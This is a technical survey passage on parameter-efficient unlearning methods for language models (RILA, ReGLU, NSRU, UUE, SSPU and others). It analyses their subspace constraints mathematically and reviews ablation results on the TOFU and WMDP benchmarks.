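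FILA takes a lot of compute and storage because it needs gradients for every weight in the model. Forgetting 10% of TOFU took 9.22 GPU hours, compared with 2.08 for training the retain-only model. VILA instead attaches a small random adapter, computes gradients only for its A and B, and multiplies their variances to approximate the variances for the full matrix. This reduced the time to 0.36 GPU hours and the storage for the importance scores from 25 GB to 0.3 GB.

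The derivation of this shortcut assumes that the mean gradients of the adapter's entries are negligible, even though the method's main correction is to subtract a mean. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is not strictly accurate, and in practice they do subtract the means from the adapter's variances. On Phi-1.5B, the correction alone improved FILA's log forget quality by between 1.0 and 2.2 on average, depending on the loss. The shortcut saves time, but adding it reduced the improvement to between 0.15 and 1.8.

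VILA's results have not transferred well to another laboratory's setup. For Llama-2-7B with the inverted hinge loss in the 10% setting, Kim and colleagues report a log forget quality of −0.40, but Xiao and colleagues obtained −11.1 when they ran VILA as a baseline. Both teams chose the run with the best forget quality among those that kept at least 95% of the original utility, so the selection rule does not explain the gap.

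### Whether subspaces escape superposition

Xiao and colleagues object to importance scores because one weight serves many concepts, and this objection applies to VILA as much as to FILA. For example, a layer might have two output numbers, with forget texts producing outputs along (1,1) and retain texts along (1,−1). Each output number is then equally active on both sets. If the gradients follow the same pattern, the two rows of W0 get the same importance, and FILA's weighted approximation becomes the ordinary singular value decomposition of W0, which does not depend on the forget set.

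The activations do contain enough information to separate the two sets. The uncentred covariance matrix is the average of hhᵀ over the outputs h. Its rows are (1,1) and (1,1) for the forget set, and (1,−1) and (−1,1) for the retain set. The two matrices have the same diagonal entries, which describe single coordinates, but their off-diagonal entries have opposite signs. Subtracting the retain matrix from the forget matrix therefore gives (1,1) as the leading direction, which carries all the forget energy and none of the retain energy.

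This works because the two directions are perpendicular. If they overlap, comparing subspaces cannot separate them completely. For example, if the forget outputs lie along (1,0) and the retain outputs along (0.6,0.8), their cosine is 0.6, and the forget direction contains all the forget energy but also 36% of the retain energy. The direction perpendicular to the retain outputs contains no retain energy but only 64% of the forget energy. Giving the two covariance matrices equal weight yields a direction near (0.95,−0.32), with 90% of the forget energy and 10% of the retain energy. Using activation subspaces therefore addresses the part of Xiao and colleagues' objection that concerns mixed coordinates, but not the part that concerns overlap.

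A covariance matrix measures only how active a direction is. A direction may hold much of the forget energy because it encodes the format of the question or the general topic, and still have little influence on the answer. Fisher information, which is computed from gradients, takes that influence into account.

### RILA and the sense in which it is optimal

For RILA, the initialisation in ReGLU, Xiao and colleagues turn their requirement on ΔWx into a single objective:

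maximise (1 − β) E_F‖ΔWx‖² − β E_R‖ΔWx‖²

where E_F and E_R are averages over forget and retain inputs and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much retained text counts.

As it stands, the objective has no maximum. Doubling ΔW multiplies both terms by four, so if any update has a positive score, larger multiples of it score as high as one likes. RILA considers only updates of the form

ΔW = QQᵀW0

where Q has r perpendicular columns of length one. QQᵀ is a projector, so these updates copy the part of W0 that writes into the subspace spanned by Q, and their size is fixed once the subspace is. Xiao and colleagues prove that RILA's starting matrices are optimal within this family, although their theorem is worded as if the result held for the objective in general.

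To find the best Q, write h = W0x for the layer's original output. The update's effect on x is then QQᵀh, the projection of h onto the subspace. Its squared length is the sum of (qᵢᵀh)² over the columns qᵢ of Q, and the average of each term over the forget set is qᵢᵀCov_F qᵢ, where Cov_F is the average of hhᵀ. The same holds for the retain set and Cov_R, so the objective becomes

Σ qᵢᵀ Cov_D qᵢ, with Cov_D = (1 − β)Cov_F − βCov_R

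By Ky Fan's theorem, the maximum of such a sum over r perpendicular unit vectors is the sum of the r largest eigenvalues of Cov_D, and the corresponding eigenvectors attain it. To see why, let cⱼ be the squared length of the j-th unit eigenvector's projection onto the subspace the vectors span. Each cⱼ lies between 0 and 1, the cⱼ add up to r, and the objective equals the sum of the eigenvalues weighted by the cⱼ. This sum is largest when the r largest eigenvalues have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. If the r-th largest eigenvalue is strictly larger than the next, no other subspace attains the maximum.

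RILA therefore sets B = Q and A = QᵀW0, where the columns of Q are the top r eigenvectors of Cov_D. Xiao and colleagues adapted the proof from *SC-LoRA* (Luo, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), which proposed the same initialisation for ordinary fine-tuning, with the new task in place of the forget set and the knowledge to preserve in place of the retain set. *SC-LoRA* defines its objective on subspaces of dimension r rather than on updates, so the problem of unlimited scaling does not arise.

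RILA compares the layer's outputs rather than its inputs because its chosen family of updates consists of projections of those outputs. If ΔW could instead take any form and only its norm were limited, the best update would be bmᵀ, where m is the top eigenvector of the same weighted difference computed from the layer's inputs and b is any unit vector. This would determine which input direction the adapter responds to, but not the direction of its output.

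Engineers must estimate the covariance matrices from samples. Xiao and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of samples, and the chosen subspace is stable if the gap between the r-th eigenvalue and the next is larger than the error. Luo and colleagues use 256 examples per dataset. With outputs of 4,096 numbers and 95% confidence, the bound for one covariance matrix is then about 0.37M², where M is the largest possible length of an output vector. This is a large error, because no eigenvalue of the matrix can exceed M². Guaranteeing an error below 0.01M² would require around 240,000 examples. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but the theorem does not show that a few hundred examples are enough.

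### What the adapter can do once training begins

Xiao and colleagues' published algorithm subtracts B_init A_init from W0 before training. The frozen remainder, (I − QQᵀ)W0, contributes nothing in the chosen subspace, so the adapter alone supplies that part of the layer's output. Their runs set the scaling factor α to twice the rank r, and LoRA software normally multiplies BA by α/r, which is 2 here. The published algorithm omits this factor. An implementation that applies it has to subtract 2B_init A_init, because subtracting only B_init A_init would double the layer's initial output in the directions associated with the forget set.

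If a retained input x has an original output h that is perpendicular to every column of Q, then Ax = Qᵀh = 0. The adapter then contributes nothing to the output for x, whatever values B takes, so at the start RILA also satisfies the input-side constraint for x. Training can undo this because it moves the rows of A towards combinations of the training inputs, which may overlap with some retained inputs. It can also turn the columns of B away from Q and towards directions that retained outputs occupy.

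Luo and colleagues say that SC-LoRA does not strongly constrain later updates, and they list this among its limitations. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics using SC-LoRA with β = 0.8, its score on NQ-open, a set of factual questions, fell from 18.9 to 10.6. With ordinary LoRA it fell to 1.1, so the starting point made a large difference, although each result comes from a single run. ReGLU adds a training penalty that pushes the columns of B away from the main retained output directions.

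### A difference of energies or a ratio

For example, a layer with three output directions might have a diagonal Cov_F with entries 9, 4 and 1, and a diagonal Cov_R with entries 10, 1 and 1. The eigenvectors of Cov_D are then the coordinate axes. The table gives each axis's score for two values of β and its ratio of forget to retain energy.

| Axis | Forget energy | Retain energy | Score, β = 0.3 | Score, β = 0.5 | Ratio |
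|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 10 | 3.3 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

With β = 0.3, a rank-one adapter starts on the first axis, where retained text has slightly more energy than forget text. With β = 0.5, it starts on the second axis, which is much more specific to the forget set. The switch happens at β = 5/14, or about 0.36.

When β is below 0.5, directions common to all text gain an advantage that grows with their energy. A direction with energy E in both sets scores (1 − 2β)E. At β = 0.3, a shared direction with an energy of 100 scores 40, which outranks any direction found only in the forget set with an energy below about 57. At β = 0.5, the shared direction scores zero whatever its energy.

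Large values of β cause a different problem. At β = 0.9, all three axes in the example have negative scores. An empty adapter would score better on the objective, but an adapter of fixed rank must still take the direction with the least negative score. Small forget sets make it more likely that an adapter has to use directions with negative scores, because Cov_D cannot have more positive eigenvalues than there are recorded forget vectors. Xiao and colleagues record one vector per example, so with the 40 questions in TOFU's 1% setting, an adapter of rank 32 has at most 40 directions with a positive score to choose from.

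Ranking directions by the ratio of forget to retain energy would select the second axis without needing β, but it can also favour directions that hold very little energy. A fourth axis with a forget energy of 0.01 and a retain energy of 0.0001 would rank first, with a ratio of 100, although it would hold less than a tenth of one per cent of the forget energy. An adapter that started there would have almost nothing to change. The ratio is also hard to estimate when the retain energy is close to zero, because a small sampling error can change it severalfold.

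The difference avoids these faults but depends on scale. If the retained activations in the example were twice as long, every entry of Cov_R would be four times as large, and β = 0.3 would select the second axis instead of the first. The same β can therefore have different effects in different layers.

Xiao and colleagues measured the forget-to-retain energy ratio in the starting adapters and found it much higher for RILA than for FILA or VILA. This confirms that RILA's initialisation achieves its objective on real activations. It is weaker evidence about forgetting, since neither FILA nor VILA is designed to maximise activation energy.

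### The balance, the rank and the cost

Xiao and colleagues varied β while keeping their other settings fixed. The table gives log forget quality on TOFU's 10% setting, where higher is better, and accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where lower is better. The original model scores 44.5% on the WMDP questions.

| Benchmark | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
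| TOFU, forget 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 | −2.3 | −3.5 | −3.6 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 38.2% | 30.1% | 36.6% | 42.6% | 40.6% |

On TOFU, β values from 0.1 to 0.5 give nearly the same results, and forgetting gets worse above 0.5. On WMDP, 0.3 is the best of the five values, 6.5 points ahead of the next best. Xiao and colleagues say results decline at high β because the retain term dominates and makes the subspace too conservative, which fits the scores in the three-axis example.

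The good result at β = 0.3 is harder to explain if RILA succeeds by finding directions specific to the forget set. At that setting, a direction has a positive score even if retained text has up to 2.3 times as much energy in it as forget text. The adapter may benefit mainly from starting in directions where the forget set has high energy, with the penalty on B and the retain loss protecting retained text. The sweep varies only β, so it cannot show whether this explanation is correct.

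The main experiments did not use 0.3 either. Xiao and colleagues searched only 0.5 and 0.7 for TOFU, and their best WMDP configurations also use one of these values. With β = 0.5 and gradient difference, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell to 28.4%, lower than any result in the sweep and about eight points below the sweep's result for 0.5. Some other setting must explain that gap, so 0.3 is not a safe default for other models or losses.

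Raising the rank helped more consistently on TOFU, where log forget quality improved from −3.3 at rank 8 to −2.8 at rank 16 and −1.4 at rank 32. Even the last value is a p-value of about 0.04, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy was 30.5%, 27.9% and 28.4% at the same ranks, so it changed little beyond rank 16. A larger adapter can cover more of the forget subspace, but each additional eigenvector separates the two sets less well than the last.

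RILA needs no gradients. It runs the model forward on the samples, builds the covariance matrices and decomposes them, and the decomposition takes most of the time regardless of the size of the forget set. Xiao and colleagues report these initialisation costs for Llama-2-7B on TOFU, in GPU hours:

| Method | Forget 1% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|
| FILA | 0.71 | 23.32 |
| VILA | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| RILA, full decomposition | 0.50 | 0.51 |
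| RILA, randomised SVD | 0.07 | 0.12 |

These figures are more than twice those of Kim and colleagues for FILA and VILA in the 10% setting, but the two teams used different GPUs. Both found that FILA needs 25 to 30 times as much GPU time as VILA. With a full decomposition, RILA is slower than VILA for the smallest forget set and faster for the largest. With randomised SVD, which approximates only the leading directions by first multiplying the matrix by a few random vectors, RILA needs the least GPU time in both settings, and it took less than 0.3 GPU hours for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2.

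An engineer who applies randomised SVD directly to Cov_D has to check the signs of the eigenvalues, because SVD ranks directions by the absolute size of their eigenvalues and Cov_D can have large negative ones. In the three-axis example with β = 0.7, the eigenvalues are −4.3, 0.5 and −0.4, so SVD ranks the first axis highest, even though RILA should avoid that axis most.

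## Keeping the update orthogonal during training

RILA sets only an adapter's initial values. During training, the forgetting loss can still turn the update towards directions that retained text uses. ReGLU limits this with a penalty, an extra loss term that grows with the overlap between the update and those directions. NSRU, UUE and UUE-L instead build a projector into the adapter, which removes the overlap whatever values the trainable matrices take.

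A one-number example shows how a penalty differs from a projector. Let b be the update's component along a protected direction, and suppose the forgetting loss is (1 − b)², which is lowest at b = 1. Adding a penalty of λb² moves the minimum to b = 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.67 for λ = 0.5 and 0.1 for λ = 9. A projector sets b to exactly 0. The penalty has an advantage when forget and retain activations nearly coincide, because a projector then removes almost every direction the adapter could use to forget, whereas a penalty still permits some forgetting, with some damage to performance on retained text.

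### ReGLU's penalty on the output matrix

Xiao and colleagues record a layer's outputs on a sample of the retain set and take the k leading eigenvectors of their uncentred covariance matrix. These become the columns of a matrix P_B, which stays fixed during training. The penalty, which they call the representation orthogonal loss, is

L_ROL = ‖BᵀP_B‖²

or the sum of the squared inner products between every column of B and every column of P_B. Because the columns of P_B are perpendicular unit vectors, this sum equals the total energy that B's columns have inside the retained output subspace. It is zero only when the output-side constraint holds exactly.

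The full training objective is

L_total = L_forget + γL_retain + λL_ROL

where L_forget can be any forgetting loss, such as the inverted hinge loss, and L_retain is the ordinary next-token loss on the retain set. (Here γ is a loss weight, unrelated to UUE's eigenvalue threshold.) Xiao and colleagues keep γ at 1 and k at 128 in all their experiments. They try λ = 0.5 and 0.7 on both benchmarks, and also 0.1 on WMDP. They attach adapters to all seven weight matrices in each block, the repeating unit of the model, which has an attention part and a feed-forward part. In Llama-2-7B, 128 directions make up 3.1% of a 4,096-number output and 1.2% of the 11,008-number outputs inside the feed-forward part.

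The matrix A does not appear in the penalty, so the adapter may still respond to retained inputs. As the earlier counterexample showed, such a response can change a retained output even if every column of B is perpendicular to the retained outputs. Only the retain loss discourages such changes, and it does so only on the texts it covers.

The penalty depends on the size of B as well as its direction. Dividing B by 10 and multiplying A by 10 leaves BA unchanged but makes the penalty 100 times smaller. Training can therefore lower the penalty without making the update more orthogonal. Dividing the penalty by ‖B‖² would prevent this.

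Combining the penalty with RILA causes a more serious problem. In the published algorithm, the adapter initially holds part of the original weights, B_init A_init, but the penalty applies to B itself rather than to the change since initialization. Suppose that a layer's original output for a retained input is (3,1), that the first coordinate is a retained direction, and that RILA has placed a rank-one adapter there. The frozen remainder produces (0,1) and the adapter produces (3,0). Halving B cuts the penalty by three quarters and changes the layer's output to (1.5,1). When the penalty reaches zero, the output is (0,1), so the layer has lost the component that the penalty should protect.

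This cannot happen with a standard LoRA start, because B begins at zero and BA is the whole change. For an adapter that starts from RILA, the corresponding penalty would be ‖P_Bᵀ(BA − B_init A_init)‖², which measures the actual change along retained outputs. The harm from the published version depends on how much RILA's starting directions overlap with P_B. RILA disfavours overlapping directions but does not exclude them, and the retain loss works against the harm during training.

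### What the orthogonality scores show

To test the penalty, Xiao and colleagues compared trained adapters with P_B on Llama-2-7B, using TOFU's 5% setting. They define s as the average squared cosine between the columns of B and the columns of P_B, and report 1 − s, so a higher score means a more orthogonal adapter. ReGLU scores 0.87 with the penalty and 0.82 without it. VILA also scores 0.82, and FILA scores 0.70.

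These numbers do not fit the definition. For any column of B, the squared cosines with k perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 1/k. With k = 128, s cannot exceed 0.0078, and even an adapter lying entirely inside the retained subspace would score at least 0.992. FILA's score of 0.70 is possible only if k is 3 or less. Averaging absolute cosines instead of squared ones does not explain that score either, because their average is at most 1/√128, or 0.088, so no score could fall below 0.91.

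The scores would make sense if s summed the squared cosines over the 128 retained directions and averaged only over the columns of B, so that 1 − s was the average share of a column's energy outside the retained subspace. ReGLU's adapter would then have 13% of its energy inside that subspace, compared with 18% without the penalty. Random columns of 4,096 numbers would have only about 3% inside and score 0.97. On this reading, the penalty removes just over a quarter of the overlap, and all four adapters still overlap with retained outputs more than a random one does. Alternatively, the diagnostic may have used only two or three retained directions, in which case it provides little information about the other 125 or so.

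The short training runs may explain why the penalty changes so little. The 5% setting has 200 forget questions, which makes about 35 steps at a batch size of 32 over five passes. Adam-type optimisers rescale each entry's step by the typical size of its gradients, so each entry moves by roughly the learning rate per step. At 10⁻⁴, the highest rate in the search for this model, a column of 4,096 numbers could move by about 0.2 at most, which is small compared with the starting length of 1 for RILA's columns. Much of the final overlap was therefore probably there at the start.

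The score does not depend on the length of B's columns, so shrinking B alone cannot explain the gain from 0.82 to 0.87. But the score leaves out A, so it doesn't measure how strongly the adapter responds to retained inputs.

### NSRU's built-in projector

Ju and colleagues build the input-side projector into the adapter itself. With P as the projector onto the retain subspace and s = α/r as the usual LoRA scaling factor, the update is

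ΔW = sBA(I − P)

P stays fixed while A and B train, so the protection described earlier holds at every step.

The projector also affects the gradients. Suppose z = (I − P)x is the editable part of an input x, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. By the chain rule, the gradient for A is sBᵀδzᵀ and the gradient for B is sδ(Az)ᵀ. Each row of A's gradient is a multiple of zᵀ, so plain gradient descent never moves A's rows towards a protected direction. If an input lies entirely in the retain subspace, z is zero and the input contributes nothing to either gradient. The retain loss can therefore correct the adapter only through the parts of retained inputs that the subspace does not capture.

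Projecting only the gradients would not keep the update orthogonal to the protected directions, because AdamW, the optimiser that Ju and colleagues use, scales each entry's step separately. Suppose that (1,1) is a protected direction and the gradient for a row of A is (1,−1), which is perpendicular to it. If the second entry's gradients have typically been twice as large as the first's, AdamW may take a step along (1,−0.5), which has a component along (1,1). This does no harm in NSRU because the projector removes that component whenever the layer runs.

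The constraint adds little memory or computation. The program computes (I − P)x as x − U(Uᵀx), where the columns of U are the protected directions, so it doesn't need to store a full d by d projector. For inputs of 4,096 numbers, storing 128 directions takes 524,288 numbers, as many as a rank-64 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. After training, an engineer can replace A with A(I − P), which gives an ordinary LoRA adapter of the same rank, and merge it into W0.

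In their main experiments, Ju and colleagues add rank-64 adapters to the four attention matrices in each of the last 16 layers. Three of these matrices compute a query, a key and a value for each token. Attention compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point and uses the results to weight their values in a sum. The fourth matrix transforms this sum. The first three matrices read the same input, so each layer has only two retain subspaces to estimate. Ju and colleagues estimate them from the whole retain split, with the 90% threshold and the cap of 128 directions described earlier. They train for 300 steps with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and batches of 32.

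### One recorded token and an adapter on every token

NSRU's projector comes from the last token of each TOFU question or WMDP sequence, but the adapter acts on every token, including those of a TOFU answer and all of a WMDP sequence of up to 1,024 tokens. The update can act on any part of these tokens' activations that lies outside the protected subspace.

Attention can pass these changes on to protected tokens. Suppose the input for a question's last token lies exactly in the retain subspace. The adapters then leave that token's query, key and value unchanged. But attention also uses the keys and values of earlier tokens, which the adapters may have altered. The attention output for the last token can therefore change, and the change carries through the remaining layers. The layer-by-layer proof from continual learning requires every token in a retained text to be protected, not just the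 last one.

Recording every token would address this, but it would probably spread the retained energy over many more directions. The cap of 128 might then leave much of that energy unprotected, and raising the cap would leave fewer directions for forgetting.

How much the adapter can do for a forget prompt depends on ‖z‖², which Ju and colleagues call the null-space energy. Let g be the gradient, with respect to the layer's output, of a score that compares the desired reply with the original answer. A small update changes this score by approximately s gᵀBAz. If neither g nor z is zero, choosing BA = εgzᵀ with a small positive ε raises the score by about sε‖g‖²‖z‖², so a rank-one update is enough to begin redirecting a single prompt. This guarantee holds only for small updates, and when ‖z‖ is small, redirecting the prompt takes a larger update, which causes more leakage.

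### A specified reply in place of the answer

Before training, Ju and colleagues have another language model write a safe response to each question in the forget set. Each response consists of a short prefix that identifies the kind of protected content involved and a reply to the user. For example, one TOFU question asks for the profession of an invented author's father. The prefix labels this as personal family information that the model should not disclose, and the reply is a refusal with an offer to discuss literary themes instead.

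The training loss is

L = L_safe + λ_f L_undesired + λ_r L_ret

The first term makes the safe response more likely, the second applies gradient ascent to the original answer, and the third is the next-token loss on retained answers. The weights λ_f and λ_r are 1 and 0.5 on TOFU, and 5 and 3 on WMDP. Each term averages over the tokens of the response, so a long refusal doesn't count more than a short original answer.

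The projector restricts the update's directions but not its size. In NSRU, only the other two loss terms and the fixed number of training steps guard against the runaway growth that gradient ascent can cause.

Ju and colleagues prefer a specified reply because suppressing an answer alone may leave partial disclosures, unstable refusals or corrupted text. Wang and colleagues object that training towards a fixed refusal can distort the model unnecessarily and hide the knowledge without removing it. NSRU's ablation supports the second part of this objection. When Ju and colleagues removed the suppression term, the model closely imitated the safe responses, but most of the original answers remained extractable. NSRU therefore needs the suppression term to make the model forget.

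Even with both terms, the specified reply differs from the ideal, which is the reply of a model trained only on the retained data. A model that had never seen the invented author would probably guess a profession or say that it did not know. NSRU trains the model to treat the question as sensitive, which may be what a company wants from a public chatbot, but the reply also reveals to the user that the question touches on something the company has chosen to protect.

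### UUE's detachable adapter

Wang and colleagues do not specify what the model should reply, and they leave the original weights unchanged. They insert a new square matrix directly after the feed-forward part of selected blocks, in layers 12 to 18 of Llama-2-7B and Zephyr-7B and layers 10 to 15 of Phi-1.5B. They chose this position because earlier research links the feed-forward parts to storing facts. The matrix starts as the identity I, so at first it leaves each activation h unchanged. Unlearning turns it into I + E, and the block then receives h + Eh.

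Removing the adapter restores the original model, so a mistaken deletion is easy to reverse. But anyone who can remove the adapter from the model files can also recover the forgotten knowledge. To prevent this, an engineer can merge the adapter into the linear layer at the end of the feed-forward part by multiplying the layer's weight matrix, and any bias, by I + E. The knowledge may still be recoverable from the merged weights, but not by removing an adapter.

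The adapter takes the output of the feed-forward part as its input, so UUE estimates its retain subspace from those outputs. It imposes the constraint E = EN, where N is the projector onto the near-null space and corresponds to I − P in NSRU.

Wang and colleagues set a target activation for the adapter at each forget-set token. They freeze the model and use gradient descent to find a vector δ that makes the original answer more likely when added to the activation h at that position. The sum a = h + δ reinforces the answer, and its opposite, −a, is the target. Minimising the distance to −a is a problem with a solution, unlike maximising the distance from a, which can grow without limit.

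Moving h to −a requires a change of −(2h + δ). If δ is much shorter than h, the target is close to −h, and the adapter mostly reverses the whole activation. This affects everything the activation encodes, including grammar and topic, and does little to single out the answer. Wang and colleagues do not report the length of δ or a run without it, so it is unclear how much the answer-reinforcing step contributes.

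### The closed-form solution

Let the columns of H_F be the activations of all forget-set tokens at one layer, and let the columns of A_F be the corresponding vectors a. UUE chooses the E that minimises

‖(I + E)H_F + A_F‖² + λ₁‖E‖², subject to E = EN

where the constant λ₁ keeps the update small. Because E = EN, the adapter sees only X = NH_F, the editable part of the activations. The task is then ridge regression, or least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, which predicts the required changes −(H_F + A_F) from X. Setting the derivative to zero gives

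(EX + H_F + A_F)Xᵀ + λ₁E = 0

and solving for E gives

E = −(H_F + A_F)Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λ₁I)⁻¹

The inverse exists for any positive λ₁, so there is exactly one solution, and it satisfies the constraint automatically.

For a single forget token with editable part x = Nh, the formula moves the activation a fraction ‖x‖²/(‖x‖² + λ₁) of the way to its target. For the forget input (2,1,1) from the earlier example, with the first two coordinates protected and δ = 0, the editable part is (0,0,1), its energy ‖x‖² is 1, and the target is (−2,−1,−1). With λ₁ = 1, the activation moves halfway, to (0,0,0). With λ₁ = 0.1, it moves 91% of the way. If the editable energy were 0.01 instead of 1, the activation would move only 1% of the way with λ₁ = 1.

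In this example, the adapter changes all three coordinates of the forget activation, though its update depends only on the third. The retained inputs (2,0,0) and (2,1,0) still pass through unchanged because their third coordinate is zero. The main strength of an input-side constraint is that the adapter can overwrite the whole forget activation based on a small part of it.

UUE's final objective has no retain loss, whereas ReGLU and NSRU both train on retained text. In UUE, therefore, only the projector and λ₁ protect retained knowledge, and later training cannot make up for anything missing from the retain sample. Wang and colleagues also compute all the projectors on the unedited model, so no projector reflects leakage from the edited layers below it.

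The eigenvalue threshold for Phi-1.5B is 0.01, which is very strict if the Gram matrix is a plain sum over tokens, as in the published definition. With 100,000 retain tokens, a direction would be editable only if the root-mean-square component along it were below about 0.0003. Wang and colleagues do not report how many directions fall below the threshold, so it is unclear whether UUE protects a small core of directions, as NSRU does, or nearly the whole space.

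The closed form makes the last step fast, but the earlier steps take most of the running time. For unlearning 1% of TOFU from Phi-1.5B, the update took 5.5% of UUE's total running time. Finding the retain subspaces and the target activations took the rest.

Because the method doesn't prescribe a reply, its outputs can be incoherent. When asked where one invented author was born, Phi-1.5B generated "I can't reliably the birthplace" after unlearning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several responses are incomplete or incoherent, and present such examples as evidence of forgetting, not of response quality.

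### UUE-L's low-rank form

UUE's matrix E has d² entries per layer. UUE-L replaces it with

E = QPN

where Q has r columns, P has r rows, and N is the same projector as before. (P here is a trainable matrix, not a projector.) With r = 32 and activations of 4,096 numbers, this reduces the trainable entries from 16,777,216 to 262,144 per layer. Wang and colleagues use rank 32 for the two 7B models and rank 16 for Phi-1.5B.

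The targets and the objective also stay the same, except that a separate constant, λ₂, replaces λ₁. The low-rank problem contains a product of two unknown matrices, so Wang and colleagues solve it by gradient descent. They start from the standard LoRA initialization. In each round, they update Q with P held fixed, then update P using the new Q.

QPN has the same algebraic form as NSRU's BA(I − P), without the scaling factor, but the two methods train the matrices on different objectives. NSRU backpropagates token-level losses through the whole model, so adapters in different layers can adjust to one another. UUE-L fits a layer's matrices to a fixed set of target activations, so training that layer requires no further passes through the model once the targets exist.

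The low rank limits what the adapter can reverse, because an update of rank 32 can add changes in at most 32 independent directions, while the activations of thousands of forget tokens usually span many more. Training UUE-L therefore has to favor the changes that reduce the total error most. With equal constants, UUE-L can never reach a lower value of the objective than UUE, whose solution is the exact minimum over a larger set of updates, so if UUE-L does better on a benchmark, the reason cannot be a closer fit to the reversed activations.

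### Editing facts into refusals

Null-space editing methods such as AlphaEdit can also be used for unlearning without a new algorithm. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat removing a fact as an edit that replaces the answer with a refusal. Stock phrases such as "I don't know" made poor targets, because the edited models gave misleading answers or failed to mention the subject of the question. Li and colleagues therefore have the model write a tailored refusal for each question before editing.

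AlphaEdit was tested on Llama-2-7B with a word-overlap score that runs from 0 to 1. After forgetting 40 facts about real authors and the world, the model scored 0.08 on those facts and 0.69 on the remaining ones. A second test used PISTOL, a set of questions about invented contracts on which the model had been fine-tuned. Forgetting 20 of these with AlphaEdit reduced the score to 0.05 on the forget set, but also to 0.25 on the retained contracts. Gradient difference forgot less, scoring 0.25 on the forget set, but kept a score of 0.80 on the retained contracts.

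AlphaEdit normally builds its projector from Wikipedia facts, which don't cover the invented contracts. The contract questions also closely resemble one another. If Li and colleagues kept the standard projector, it protected the wrong sample, so the heavy loss on retained contracts would be expected and would not be evidence against null-space constraints in general.

### Confining changes to forget directions

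The remaining variant, SSPU, reverses the constraint by penalising weight changes outside a subspace associated with the forget set. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose it in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*. They find the subspace with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and many correspond to recognisable topics.

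SSPU measures each feature's average squared activity on the forget and retain sets. It discards features whose ratio of forget to retain activity falls below a cut-off, then keeps the K features most active on the forget set. Let F be a matrix with perpendicular unit columns that span their directions. For a change D in a weight matrix, arranged so that the dimensions match, the penalty is

‖(I − FFᵀ)D‖²

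The trained matrices widen the activation at the start of the feed-forward part in the first three layers of Gemma-2-2B. Their inputs, but not their outputs, have the same width as the autoencoder's directions, so the orthogonality constraint is soft and applies only on the input side.

Confining changes to forget directions can protect knowledge that the retain sample misses, as long as that knowledge uses other directions. The penalty doesn't protect retained text that shares the forget directions. For that text, SSPU relies on its feature selection and on a separate loss that keeps retained activations near their original values. The penalty also leaves up to 44% of the dimensions unconstrained, because SSPU uses 1,024 features in a model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions.

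The forgetting loss resembles RMU's, but its target vector comes from the span of the K features least active on the forget set. The SSPU paper describes this span as orthogonal to all forget-relevant directions, but the construction does not ensure that, because it makes directions orthogonal only within each of the two sets, not between them. The published algorithm also draws a new random target for every batch. If opposite targets are equally likely, they cancel on average, and the loss mainly pulls forget activations towards zero.

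SSPU lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions by a reported 3.22% compared with RMU. SSPU changes both the target and the permitted directions, so this comparison alone does not show how much the subspace penalty contributes.

### The constraints side by side

The table gives the share of directions, which is different from the share of retained energy. In NSRU, about 3% of the directions can hold most of the energy at the recorded token position. For SSPU, "protected" means only that the penalty discourages changes in those directions, whether or not retained text uses them.

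| Method | Side constrained | Hard or soft | How the subspace is estimated | Share of directions protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGLU | Output | Soft | Top 128 eigenvectors of retain-set outputs, one vector per example | 3.1% of 4,096; 1.2% of 11,008 |
| NSRU | Input | Hard | SVD of retain-set inputs, one token per example, 90% of the energy among 128 candidates | At most 3.1% of 4,096 |
| UUE and UUE-L | Input | Hard | Gram matrix of all retain tokens, eigenvalues at or above a threshold | Not reported |
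| AlphaEdit with refusals | Input | Hard | Gram matrix of sampled fact keys, eigenvalues above a threshold | Depends on the threshold |
| SSPU | Input | Soft | Everything outside the span of selected forget features | At least 56% of 2,304 |

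## What the experiments show about retained abilities

Ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a method and keep the rest, provide the most direct evidence about the effect of an orthogonality constraint. Comparisons between complete methods are harder to interpret, because the methods usually also differ in loss, learning rate and training length.

### NSRU with and without its projector

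Ju and colleagues removed NSRU's components one at a time, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and TOFU's 5% setting. In the table, extraction strength is the share of an original answer, counted back from its end, that the model still reproduces exactly when it always picks the most likely token. Retain ROUGE measures how much the model's answers to questions about the remaining authors overlap with the correct wording.

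| Model | Extraction strength | Retain ROUGE | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.957 | 0.980 | 0.626 |
| NSRU | 0 | 0.963 | 0.686 |
| No projector (standard LoRA) | 0 | 0.902 | 0.612 |
| No retain loss | 0 | 0.297 | 0 |
| No safe-response loss | 0 | 0.916 | 0.603 |
| Safe response without its prefix | 0 | 0.864 | 0.636 |
| No suppression loss | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.627 |

Retain ROUGE falls 0.078 below the original model's score with standard LoRA but only 0.017 below it with the projector, so the projector prevents nearly four fifths of that loss. It also raises model utility by 0.074 compared with standard LoRA.

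The projector accounts for a modest part of NSRU's lead over other methods. The strongest competitor for retained ability in the same experiment was TRU, an earlier method that also trains towards specified replies. It scored 0.465 on retain ROUGE and 0.485 on utility, well below NSRU without any projector. The projector adds about an eighth of NSRU's lead over TRU in retain ROUGE and a little over a third in utility. The wording of the safe responses mattered more than the projector for retain ROUGE, which dropped further when Ju and colleagues left out the prefix.

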